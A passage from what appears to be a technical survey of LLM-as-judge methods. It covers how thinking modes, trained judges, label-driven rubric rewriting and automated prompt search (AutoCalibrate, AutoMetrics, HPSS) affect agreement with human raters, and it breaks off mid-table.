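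The labels in both parts are raters' opinions, despite the name "verifiable". Three annotators from a pool of nine computer science PhD students judged each pair. For the reasoning tasks, Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong, so a judge couldn't identify the preferred solution just by solving the problem. It had to match the annotators' views on which solution was more logical, more concise or better grounded in the image.

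InternVL3.5 has a thinking switch, while Qwen3-VL comes in separate Instruct and Thinking versions. The table shows average accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Comparison | Open-ended tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Thinking off → on | 59.1% → 61.0% | 62.0% → 65.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Thinking off → on | 65.4% → 65.1% | 71.4% → 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Instruct → Thinking | 54.2% → 60.6% | 56.9% → 70.7% |
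| Qwen3-VL-32B | Instruct → Thinking | 65.5% → 64.9% | 71.4% → 73.9% |

Both small judges agreed more with human raters in their reasoning versions, and the large ones changed little. Three of the four judges gained more on reasoning tasks than on open-ended ones, but InternVL3.5-38B lost more on reasoning tasks. The biggest improvements come from the Qwen3-VL pairs, each of which compares two different models. The small InternVL judge is the same model with reasoning turned on or off. Turning it on added about 20 correct verdicts out of 1,000 on open-ended tasks and about 17 out of 425 on reasoning tasks, and either gain could be partly luck.

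Thinking probably helped the small judges by making them follow the criterion more closely. Suppose people find response A more complete but response B more accurate. A judge that picks its overall favorite both times will get one of the two criteria wrong. On open-ended tasks, InternVL3.5-8B got both criteria right in 25% of such conflicts without thinking, which is no better than guessing, and in 32% with thinking. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 18% to 37%. Chiang and Lee similarly suggest that a judge follows the written criterion more closely when it analyzes the text first.

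The prompt required a detailed justification before the verdict in both modes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a thinking trace to a written justification, and comparing it with a verdict given without justification might produce a different result.

### Larger gains when the labels record correctness

Thinking helps much more on RewardBench, whose labels are mostly about correctness. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with thinking off and on. Each model judged every pair of responses in both orders.

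| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% | 51.9% → 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 67.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% | 79.1% → 89.7% |

The mean rose by about 10 points at every model size. Much of this came from the math and code pairs in the Reasoning category, where the gains were 19 to 21 points. The gap between the two modes was larger in Reasoning than in Chat Hard for all three models, although Jayarao and colleagues describe Chat Hard as consistently having the largest gap. On Chat Hard, which includes LLMBar's misleading answers, thinking added only 2 points for the smallest model but 19 for the largest, the reverse of the pattern in *Multi-Crit*. A model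 may need a certain level of ability before reasoning helps it on a given task, and may stop gaining once it can do the task without reasoning. Neither study covers a wide enough range of models to test this.

Thinking also improved accuracy more than worked examples did, with less computation. Adding seven labeled comparisons as examples to the 4-billion-parameter judge's prompt raised its mean accuracy by 4.5 points and multiplied its computation by 8.2, because the judge had to read all seven before every verdict. Thinking raised accuracy by 10.5 points and multiplied computation by 1.8.

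On safety, however, a rubric that defined a proper refusal helped more than thinking did. The 4B judge reached 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with thinking, and the 1.7B judge reached 84.5% and 71.7%. Whether a chatbot should refuse a borderline request depends on someone's policy, and a judge can't work out a policy it hasn't been given. The same may be true of many human ratings, which depend on conventions that the raters learned from their instructions.

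Thinking made the 4B judge more consistent as well. When the two responses swapped places, its verdict stayed the same 91% of the time, up from 83% without thinking. It was also less affected by irrelevant additions to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one response. Lower sensitivity to order is useful, but it isn't evidence that the judge agrees with people.

### How much thinking costs, and when it is worth it

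Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, also switched thinking on and off in Qwen3 judges. They tested the judges on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench, which pairs responses to hard questions in coding, math, logic and academic subjects. The labels again mostly reflect correctness. The prompt asked for a short explanation even with thinking off, so the gains from thinking are in addition to any from the explanation.

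| Judge | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens, relative to thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times |

Thinking improved the 1.7B judge the most but also added the most computation, and the judge still did worse than the 4B judge without thinking. Someone who can run the 4B model would therefore do better to switch to it than to turn on thinking in the 1.7B model. But the 4B judge with thinking was over 4 points more accurate than the 8B judge without it, so turning on thinking in the 4B model is better than switching to the 8B model without thinking.

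These ratios differ greatly from the 1.8 that Jayarao and colleagues report, probably because the two groups counted different things. A count of total computation includes reading the prompt and both responses, which a judge must do in either mode. A count of the tokens a judge writes excludes that reading, so a long trace raises the ratio much more.

The gains from thinking were largest in math and coding, both overall and per token, and small or negative in safety and knowledge. In one math pair, the problem involved counting the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50, where 49 counts twice. Without thinking, the judge preferred the more detailed solution, which had miscounted 49. With thinking, it redid the calculation, got 8 and chose the other solution. But on a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork, the judge was right without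 thinking and wrong with it.

The knowledge questions have definite answers too, so correctness labels alone don't guarantee a gain. A judge that never learned a fact can't work it out as it could a sum.

Because thinking pays off on only some items, Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network, which they call a router, to decide when to use it. They first ran the judge in both modes on 40,000 labeled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router sees a numerical summary of the question and both responses, and learns to maximize accuracy while keeping the average cost below a budget:

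$$\max_{\pi}\;E[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[c]\le C.$$

Here $\pi$ is the router's policy, $r$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the number of tokens used relative to judging without thinking, and $C$ is the budget. Training handles the budget by applying a penalty $\lambda$ to each unit of $c$ and raising $\lambda$ when the router exceeds the budget. Suppose the judge has a 70% chance of being right without thinking and a 90% chance with it, and thinking raises $c$ by 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.03, the gain of 0.20 exceeds the penalty of 0.15, so the router should choose thinking. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the penalty is 0.25 and it should not.

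A router can fail when new items differ from the ones it learned from. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained theirs for a pessimistic mix of items, giving more weight to pairs on which its current choices led to wrong verdicts. In the setting for their main tests, a wrong verdict counted $e$ (about 2.7) times as much as a right one. The method can also give extra weight to expensive items, but they didn't use that option in those tests.

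On held-out pairs from the same sources as the training data, the router matched or beat a judge that always thought, with roughly half the compute. It can outperform that judge because thinking sometimes turns a right verdict into a wrong one. On the three benchmarks, with a budget of 4, the router was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best of three earlier routing methods. Asking the judge whether it needed to think did not work, because it answered yes for more than 99% of items.

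The method does not require correctness labels. A router trained on human ratings could learn which items a thinking judge rates the same way people do, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this. If thinking seldom improves agreement on a task, such a router could at most save money there.

### Training a judge to reason about scores

The models above learned to reason by solving problems. Training them to judge can increase agreement more, though it isn't always clear how much of the gain comes from the reasoning.

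Zhan and colleagues turned experts' annotations of earlier WMT translations into about 12,000 short traces that list the errors, grade their severity and add up the penalties, and trained three reasoning models on them. On the 2024 data, the average accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter QwQ against expert ratings rose from 68.3% to 72.2%, and the two smaller models gained 5.9 and 8.7 points. The trained models also used about 35 times fewer thinking tokens. Short traces that followed the raters' procedure evidently worked better than long ones that didn't. But the models also learned from thousands of expert scores, and the experiment didn't include a model trained to give those scores without a trace, which might have improved just as much.

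Training on people's overall preferences may not be enough when the judge has to apply separate criteria. R1-Reward, a judge trained to reason with reinforcement learning, did about as well on *Multi-Crit* as its base model. It averaged 55.8% accuracy on open-ended tasks, compared with 54.4% for the base model, and 54.5% on reasoning tasks, compared with 55.3%.

Chiang, Lee and Lukasik's TRACT, which trains a judge to reason and then score, includes a version without reasoning. It also changes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The usual loss treats a score as just another token. If the target is 5, the loss is $-\ln p(5)$, where $p(5)$ is the probability that the judge gives to 5, regardless of how the rest of the probability is distributed. A judge that gives 40% to 5 and 60% to 4 therefore has the same loss, 0.92, as one that gives 40% to 5 and 60% to 1, even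 though 4 is much closer to the target than 1 is.

TRACT adds the squared difference between the judge's mean score and the target $y$:

$$\Big(\sum_{s} s\,p(s)-y\Big)^2.$$

The first judge's mean is 4.4 and the second's is 2.6, so the penalties are 0.36 and 5.76. The usual loss still trains the judge to write its reasoning, but when the target score is 5, predicting 4 now incurs a smaller penalty than predicting 1.

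With this kind of loss, reasoning raised the judge's average Pearson correlation by only 0.027. For a conventionally trained judge, taking the mean instead of the written score had raised the correlation by 0.096 with no change to training. Treating scores as numbers therefore mattered more than reasoning did. Many of the target scores came from GPT-4, so part of the 0.027 gain is in agreement with GPT-4 rather than with human raters.

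## How can a judge's criteria be rewritten from human labels?

Training a judge on human scores requires access to its weights, but a developer with only API access can still use the scores to rewrite the criteria in the judge's prompt. This could help because raters apply standards that their written instructions leave out. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes one reason: people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they need to grade some outputs before they can put their criteria into words, and their criteria change as they grade.

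Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tested how much written instructions can convey by having four open models score a shop chatbot's replies with either a short rubric or the full guidelines given to the human raters. The full guidelines raised agreement on toxicity for all four models but had mixed effects on bias and personalization. When they instead kept the short rubric and trained 32 numerical vectors, placed before the prompt, on the human labels, agreement rose for every model on every criterion.

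Some of what the models learned was probably just how to use the scale. One model had partly reversed the toxicity scale, on which 5 means harmless, and flipping its scores would have raised Krippendorff's alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. Nobody can read or edit the trained vectors, but other methods use labels to write criteria in ordinary language, which a person can check.

### Drafting criteria from scored examples

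Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, introduced an early method of this kind, AutoCalibrate. It searches for the criteria $C$ that maximize the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts':

$$C^*=\arg\max_{C}\; f\big(\{(\hat s_i(C),\,s_i)\}\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the experts' score for text $i$, $\hat s_i(C)$ is the judge's score when its prompt contains $C$, and $f$ is a correlation coefficient. For the coherence of summaries, the search works like this:

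1. Pick 4 to 12 expert-scored summaries at random and ask GPT-4 to infer the scoring rule that explains their scores. Repeating this with different samples gives about 60 drafts.
2. Have GPT-4 score the expert-scored set with each draft, and keep the drafts that correlate best with the experts.
3. Show GPT-4 a few summaries on which a surviving draft disagreed strongly with the experts, and ask it to improve the wording or add a missing rule.
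4. Test the revised versions on the expert scores too, and choose the best of all the drafts and revisions.

In one case, the revision step added a rule to the fluency criterion that a summary should have the right format (for example, it should not be a bulleted list). A judge would be unlikely to infer this rule from the word "fluency". Spearman's ρ rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

Each draft needs only 4 to 16 scored examples, depending on the task. Testing the drafts takes a larger labeled set, whose size the paper doesn't give. The table shows GPT-4's Spearman correlation with human scores at each stage. SFRES and SFHOT contain sentences generated from data about restaurants and hotels.

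| Dataset and criterion | No criteria | Drafted criteria | Drafted and refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsRoom, coherence | 0.557 | 0.593 | 0.602 |
| NewsRoom, relevance | 0.574 | 0.619 | 0.656 |
| NewsRoom, informativeness | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| NewsRoom, fluency | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.640 |
| SummEval, coherence | 0.535 | not reported | 0.570 |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.466 | not reported | 0.500 |
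| SummEval, fluency | 0.440 | not reported | 0.487 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.532 | not reported | 0.560 |
| SFRES, informativeness | 0.283 | 0.300 | 0.315 |
| SFRES, naturalness | 0.389 | 0.405 | 0.416 |
| SFHOT, informativeness | 0.315 | 0.345 | 0.357 |
| SFHOT, naturalness | 0.389 | 0.425 | 0.440 |
| QAGS (CNN), factual consistency | 0.649 | 0.724 | 0.744 |
| QAGS (XSum), factual consistency | 0.637 | 0.651 | 0.662 |

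Every correlation rose by 0.025 to 0.095. Where the paper reports both stages, drafting accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain. On SummEval, though, AutoCalibrate stayed slightly below G-Eval on coherence (0.570 against 0.582) and consistency (0.500 against 0.507). Liu, Yang and colleagues report a higher average for AutoCalibrate, 0.529 against 0.514, but G-Eval's printed average of 0.514 is inconsistent with the four correlations they list for it, which average 0.523. AutoCalibrate needs only one score per text, while G-Eval needs 20.

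It is hard to tell what the labels contributed, because the baseline listed the criteria without defining them, and any sensible definitions might have helped. A fairer baseline would have used the human raters' own guidelines, or criteria that GPT-4 wrote without seeing any scores. Adding G-Eval's evaluation steps to the finished criteria did not change the average correlation.

The paper also describes no held-out set, so the final correlations may have been measured on the same labels used to select the criteria. If 60 drafts were equally good and chance typically shifted each one's measured correlation by 0.01, the highest-scoring draft would appear about 0.023 better than it is, which is nearly the whole gain on QAGS (XSum).

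The rewritten coherence criterion for SummEval penalizes summaries that omit important details or contradict the article, although SummEval scores relevance and consistency separately. Some of the gain may therefore come from scoring overall quality rather than coherence, as with G-Eval's coherence steps.

### Testing a rewritten rubric on new essays

*Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) used a separate test set and compared its rubrics with the official ones. In each of ten rounds, a model scored ten essays and explained its scores. It then received the human scores and proposed a new rubric, which replaced the old one only if it raised agreement on another 100 essays. The process used 200 labeled essays.

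Harada and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes mismatches in proportion to the square of their size. One experiment compared starting from the official rubric, a simplified version of it, and a single line asking for a score on the scale.

| Starting rubric | ASAP essays, before → after | TOEFL11 essays, before → after |
|---|---|---|
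| Official | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Simplified | 0.33 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| One line | 0.17 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.64 |

The rubric developed from a single line did better than the official one on both datasets. The labels therefore contained much of what the judge needed, and starting from the official rubric may have limited the search. The new rubrics contained rules of the form "if the essay does X, give it score Y".

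The gains depended heavily on the dataset. Rewriting the official rubric helped four of five models on ASAP but only two on TOEFL11, where the human scores have three levels and agreement was already high. Weighted kappa falls when a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient, so some of the large gains on ASAP may come from correcting this bias rather than from ranking the essays better. A correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores would have helped to separate the two effects.

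### Inferring the reasoning behind a label

A score of 2 for a story doesn't show what the rater disliked about it. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct the missing reasons with a reasoning model, then rewrite the raters' guidelines based on the results.

For each labeled text, the model receives the original guidelines and writes 16 reasoning traces, each ending in a score. The method keeps the first trace whose score matches the human score and discards the text if none does. A language model then summarizes ten traces for each score level into step-by-step instructions. To rewrite the rubric, it extracts short criticisms from 50 traces per level, groups similar ones, and turns the most typical into a new description of each level. A five-point scale therefore needs traces for roughly 250 labeled texts, although a version that used fewer than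 half as many worked almost as well on story engagement.

The rubric for the complexity of a short story changed roughly as follows:

| Score | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very simple, nothing elaborate | Very simple and shallow, with no developed elements |
| 2 | Fairly simple, few elaborate elements | A few elements that are underdeveloped or disconnected |
| 3 | Some complexity, but shallow in places | Several elements, but not developed or combined well |
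| 4 | Mostly complex, with small shallow areas | Several developed elements woven together, with small areas to improve |
| 5 | Complex and elaborate throughout | Many layers, such as world-building and character depth, that form a coherent whole |

The new instructions also tell the judge to list the story's characters, events, themes and setting before scoring, and to credit ambitious ideas even if the story doesn't fully realize them. With the original guidelines, Claude gave one story a 1 and DeepSeek gave it a 3. With the new ones, both gave it a 2, as the human raters had. The rewritten rubric covers coherence, which the dataset rates separately, much as AutoCalibrate's coherence criterion included a related quality.

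Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested the guidelines on held-out texts with four judges: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They made one set from DeepSeek-R1's traces and another from traces by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The table gives the judges' average Kendall's τ with human scores and their agreement with each other, measured by an intraclass correlation that reaches 1 when their scores differ only by a constant.

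| Task and criterion | τ with humans, R1 traces | τ with humans, gpt-oss traces | Agreement among judges, R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, complexity | 0.428 → 0.512 | 0.428 → 0.401 | 0.613 → 0.700 |
| Stories, engagement | 0.303 → 0.380 | 0.303 → 0.391 | 0.883 → 0.810 |
| Student essays, overall | 0.421 → 0.491 | 0.421 → 0.459 | 0.560 → 0.602 |
| Summaries, consistency | 0.166 → 0.188 | 0.166 → 0.177 | 0.405 → 0.501 |
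| Summaries, fluency | 0.142 → 0.192 | 0.142 → 0.190 | 0.352 → 0.395 |
| Translation, overall | 0.347 → 0.368 | 0.347 → 0.356 | 0.633 → 0.672 |
| Chatbot replies, correctness | 0.354 → 0.370 | 0.354 → 0.378 | 0.578 → 0.649 |
| Chatbot replies, helpfulness | 0.366 → 0.390 | 0.366 → 0.376 | 0.615 → 0.636 |
| Average | 0.316 → 0.361 | 0.316 → 0.341 | 0.580 → 0.621 |

Agreement with humans rose in 15 of 16 comparisons, mostly by less than 0.05. The exception was story complexity with gpt-oss traces. Only three of the eight gains with R1 traces were statistically significant, but the tests compared just four judges and could easily miss a real effect.

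The more helpful change depended on what the original guidelines lacked. New instructions helped more for judging the correctness of chatbot replies, where the original guidelines had a detailed rubric but no procedure. A new rubric helped more for judging the consistency of summaries, where the original scale was vague.

These results mostly concern texts on which people agreed. For stories, summaries and translations, Zhang, Gao and colleagues dropped items whose human scores had a standard deviation above 1, which left only 6,934 of the 19,950 translations. The gain may therefore not extend to texts on which raters disagree.

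### Is a matching trace the rater's reason?

A trace can reach the rater's score for a different reason. Someone may give a story a 2 because its ending is dull, while the model gives it a 2 because the plot jumps around. The filter checks only the score, so it keeps the model's trace anyway. Even if the model's own reading leads to the human score only 10% of the time, the probability that at least one of its 16 traces matches is $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%. Such texts could also reveal the most about the raters' unstated standards, because the model usually disagrees with people about them.

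Zhang, Gao and colleagues concede that a matching trace is more likely, but not certain, to resemble the rater's thinking. They leave the validity of the traces outside the paper's scope and argue that imperfect traces are worth using if they improve a judge. But their conclusion calls the traces "high-fidelity proxies" for human reasoning, which their experiments don't establish. For future datasets, they suggest that raters choose from several traces the one closest to their own reasoning, which would take less effort than writing one.

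One of those experiments suggests that the traces can be useful even if they don't give the raters' actual reasons. The researchers told a model the human score, had it write an explanation to fit, and kept the explanation if another model could infer the score from it. Guidelines based on these explanations raised τ from 0.354 to 0.376 on the correctness of chatbot replies, slightly more than guidelines based on R1's traces did. On story engagement, they produced only about a third of the gain that the R1-based guidelines did.

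A more informative test would be to rewrite the guidelines from all the traces, including those that reached the wrong score. If agreement rose just as much, the gain would come from the extra detail in the guidelines and not from the human labels. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

### Using labels to weight several judges

Labels can also determine how much each criterion should count. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates 17 judges from a task description and human feedback. Ten apply a single criterion each, five have detailed rubrics, one has labeled examples in its prompt, and one gets its prompt from an automatic search. The method adds existing metrics from a collection of 48, keeps the 30 candidates that seem most relevant, and runs them on the labeled texts.

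It then combines them by partial least squares, a form of regression suited to many overlapping measures and few labels. If $X$ contains the candidates' standardized scores and $y$ the human labels, the weights are

$$w^*=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\operatorname{cov}(Xw,y)^2.$$

Each candidate's weight is proportional to its correlation with the labels. If two candidates have correlations of 0.4 and 0.3, their weights are 0.8 and 0.6. A text that scores one standard deviation above average on the first and half a standard deviation below average on the second gets a combined score of $0.8-0.3=0.5$. AutoMetrics keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, recalculates the weights, and drops any generated judge whose weight is negative.

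The table compares AutoMetrics with a single judge that received the human raters' original instructions. It shows Kendall's τ with human feedback on test data.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, single judge → AutoMetrics | Qwen3-32B, single judge → AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.272 → 0.321 | 0.294 → 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.259 → 0.324 | 0.334 → 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 → 0.334 | 0.272 → 0.382 |
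| Code suggestions | 0.069 → 0.160 | 0.025 → 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.199 → −0.034 | 0.276 → 0.365 |

AutoMetrics did better in nine of ten comparisons, though its lead on chatbot helpfulness with Qwen is within the margin of error. It failed on travel plans with GPT-4o-mini. That task had only 37 labeled examples for training, few enough for a useless metric to match the labels by luck. On the three datasets where Ryan and colleagues varied the number of labeled examples, performance leveled off at about 80 examples.

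Part of the gain may come from combining several scores, which averages out some of their errors. But AutoMetrics also beat DnA-Eval in nine of ten comparisons. DnA-Eval is an earlier method that also combines several criteria but chooses and weights them without labels, so the labels probably account for some of the gain.

### Would criteria written without labels do as well?

Human labels may add little to what a model has already learned about general preferences between chatbot responses. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) extracted criteria from 1,000 pairs of responses with human preferences and tested them on 3,000 other pairs from each of four datasets. It first favored criteria that often distinguished the two responses, but some of these predicted preference poorly. For example, length may differ in many pairs even though the longer response is preferred only about half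 the time. Keeping only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher raised the judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

But AgentEval, which writes criteria from a task description without using preferences, reached 68.2%. The labels helped remove bad criteria, yet the remaining criteria were barely better than those written without labels. For one of the three judges, Qwen3-32B, the improved criteria were worse than no criteria. Labels may matter more for tasks such as exam essays, where raters follow local conventions that a model can't guess.

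Another approach that needs no human labels is to clarify the parts of a rubric on which judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split each rubric into clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the ones on which five judges disagreed most. On SummEval, this raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069 in Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with the experts, measured by τ, changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and Topical-Chat, neither kind of agreement improved detectably.

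Han and Kim explain that an unclear clause has several possible readings, and without labels the editing model can't determine which one the raters used, so it can lead every judge to the same wrong reading. On story engagement, however, the judges in the experiments with inferred traces agreed less with each other after the rewrite but more with people. Agreement among judges is therefore a poor substitute for human labels when choosing between versions of a rubric. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

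## How does a search over the whole judge prompt work, and what does it gain?

Besides criteria, a judge's prompt sets the rating scale, may ask for an explanation and may include scored examples. These parts can interact. For instance, a 100-point scale might help only if the prompt also includes examples that people scored on that scale. AutoCalibrate drafted criteria, tested them against human labels, kept the best and revised them. Other methods apply the same loop to the whole prompt, usually repeating it until they have run a set number of tests.

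The simplest search, best-of-N sampling, stops after one round and can make the prompt worse. *SPLICE* (2026) tested it on a rubric for rating chatbot responses, using six judge models and human ratings on five criteria. Agreement with the human ratings was lower with the resulting rubric than with the hand-written one it started from. This should rarely happen if the original prompt stays among the candidates and there are enough labels to compare them reliably.

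### Eight settings and 12,960 prompts

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, describe a judge prompt by eight settings:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Rating scale | 1–3, 1–5, 1–10, 1–50, 1–100 |
| Scored examples | 0, 3, 5, 10 |
| Criteria | None, written by people, written by the judge |
| Reference answer | None, written by the judge beforehand, written by the judge while rating |
| Chain-of-thought | None, before the score, after the score |
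| Evaluation steps | No, yes |
| Questions about the particular item | No, yes |
| Order of task description, rules and text | Six possible orders |

The judge writes up to three item-specific questions in advance, such as whether a summary mentions a key point of the article. The options combine into 12,960 possible prompts. Testing them all on half of SummEval would take over 10 million judgments per criterion, so HPSS tests only 71 of the prompts.

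HPSS starts from the MT-Bench prompt for rating single answers, which uses human-written criteria and asks for an explanation before the score. It then changes one setting at a time, which gives 20 more prompts, and uses the results to estimate each option's advantage. This is the correlation the option produced minus the average for all options of that setting. If the five scales give correlations of 0.46, 0.50, 0.53, 0.51 and 0.50, the average is 0.50 and the third scale has an advantage of 0.03.

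The other 50 prompts come from an iterative search. HPSS keeps the five best prompts so far and tries to make two new ones from each of them in every round. About four times in five it changes a single setting, a step called exploration. Every possible change gets a score,

$$B=A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{old}}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{M_{\text{new}}}},$$

where $A_{\text{new}}$ and $A_{\text{old}}$ are the advantages of the new and current options, $t$ is the number of the search step, and $M_{\text{new}}$ is how often the new option has appeared so far. The last term is a bonus for options with little data behind them. HPSS then picks a change at random, with probability proportional to $e^{B/\tau}$. Wen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 4 and $\tau$ to 5.

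Suppose that at step 30 the current scale has an advantage of 0. A second scale has an advantage of 2 and has appeared nine times, so its bonus is 2.5 and its score is 4.5. A third has an advantage of 1 but has appeared once, so its bonus is 7.4 and its score is 8.4. HPSS is about 2.2 times as likely to try the third scale as the second, because the third scale's low estimate is based on a single test.

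HPSS uses each exploration result to update its estimate of the new option's advantage. If the current prompt has a correlation of 0.50 and its scale has an advantage of −1, meaning 0.01 below average, an average scale should give 0.51. A new scale that reaches 0.54 therefore gets an estimate of +3 from this test. HPSS averages this with its earlier estimates, then shifts the advantages of all the scales so that they again average zero.

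About one time in five, HPSS instead moves to the untested prompt whose eight options have the highest total advantage. This step, called exploitation, can change many settings at once, so it can move the search away from a group of similar prompts. Adding up the advantages assumes that the settings don't interact, but a poor choice wastes only one test, since HPSS checks each prompt before keeping it.

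### How much HPSS gained

Wen and colleagues searched on half of each dataset and tested the winning prompt on the other half, so luck in picking that prompt doesn't inflate the results. The table shows average Spearman correlations on the test half. SFHOT and SFRES are the hotel and restaurant datasets from the AutoCalibrate tests, and HANNA contains short stories.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench prompt | GPT-4o-mini, best other optimizer | GPT-4o-mini, HPSS | Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench prompt | Qwen2.5-14B, best other optimizer | Qwen2.5-14B, HPSS |
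|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.564 | 0.454 | 0.522 | 0.560 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.562 | 0.695 | 0.740 | 0.511 | 0.640 | 0.697 |
| SFHOT | 0.346 | 0.410 | 0.431 | 0.321 | 0.344 | 0.366 |
| SFRES | 0.335 | 0.356 | 0.405 | 0.241 | 0.360 | 0.398 |
| HANNA | 0.464 | 0.518 | 0.545 | 0.406 | 0.487 | 0.519 |

Wen and colleagues report an average relative gain of 29.4% over the MT-Bench prompt. The average correlation rose from about 0.41 to 0.52, which is still much more than most changes to the criteria achieved. The percentage is high partly because some starting correlations were low, especially Qwen's 0.241 on SFRES. Groundedness also accounts for nearly half of GPT-4o-mini's gain on Topical-Chat. The correlation on that criterion rose from 0.530 to 0.866, while the other three rose by 0.11 to 0.15. Whether a reply uses the supplied fact is close to a yes-or-no question,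 so a prompt that gets the judge to treat it as one could easily cause such a jump.

HPSS beat four other optimizers on all five datasets with both judges. In APE, a model rewords the best prompts. In OPRO, a model proposes a new combination of settings based on the best ones so far and their correlations. A greedy search makes five random changes and keeps the best, and a stepwise search chooses one setting at a time. APE, the only one that changed wording rather than settings, had the lowest average for both judges. Settings may matter more than phrasing, but the judge models did the rewording, and a stronger model might have written better prompts.

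Wen and colleagues tested a version of HPSS on Qwen without the advantage estimates, which is the closest thing to a random search. Its average correlation across the five datasets was 0.478, compared with 0.387 for the MT-Bench prompt and 0.508 for the full method. Three-quarters of the gain therefore came from trying many combinations and keeping the best, and the remaining quarter came from using the advantage estimates to choose which combinations to try.

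The gains were smaller when Qwen compared two responses. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, or about 12 more correct verdicts out of 510, which could be due to chance. It rose from 79.2% to 84.7% on AUTO-J, another set of human preferences, and from 61.9% to 77.8% on LLMBar's instruction-following pairs. Wen and colleagues suggest that existing prompts for comparing responses were already good. On AUTO-J, the best prompt differed from the original in only one setting.

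A search for one criterion on one dataset cost about $8 with GPT-4o-mini. The human labels are likely to cost far more.

### What the search reveals about reasoning

HPSS also tests chain-of-thought and evaluation steps alongside many other changes to the prompt. When Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time for GPT-4o-mini on Topical-Chat, chain-of-thought made a negligible difference to agreement, and item-specific questions lowered it. The next table shows the advantages of selected options at the end of the search, averaged over all datasets and criteria. A value of +1 means a correlation 0.01 above the average for that setting.

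| Option | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No chain-of-thought | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Explanation before the score | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Explanation after the score | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| No evaluation steps | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Evaluation steps | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| No item-specific questions | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| Item-specific questions | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Scale of 1–3 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Scale of 1–10 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
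| Scale of 1–100 | +2.2 | +0.7 |
| No scored examples | −2.2 | +0.5 |
| Ten scored examples | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| No reference answer | +9.0 | +5.5 |
| Reference written while rating | −13.0 | −4.4 |

On average, reasoning and evaluation steps made little difference. Asking for an explanation first lowered GPT-4o-mini's correlation by about 0.01 compared with asking for none. Replacing a 3-point scale with a 10-point one raised it by 0.05, probably because each judge gave a single whole-number score per text, and a 3-point scale produces many ties.

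The single score may also explain why reasoning made so much less difference here than in Chiang and Lee's experiments, which averaged 20 ratings. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are also newer than GPT-3.5 and may handle a score-only format better.

Writing a reference answer while rating made the judge's ratings worse, even though GPT-4 graded math answers better when it solved the problem first. Stories and summaries have many good versions, so a judge that has just written its own may mark down a text for differing from it.

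These averages hide a lot of variation. The effect of putting an explanation first had a standard deviation of about 2 hundredths across datasets and criteria, so it helped on some and hurt on others. Wen and colleagues list the best prompt found for four criteria:

| | SFHOT, naturalness | HANNA, complexity | SFRES, informativeness | Topical-Chat, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
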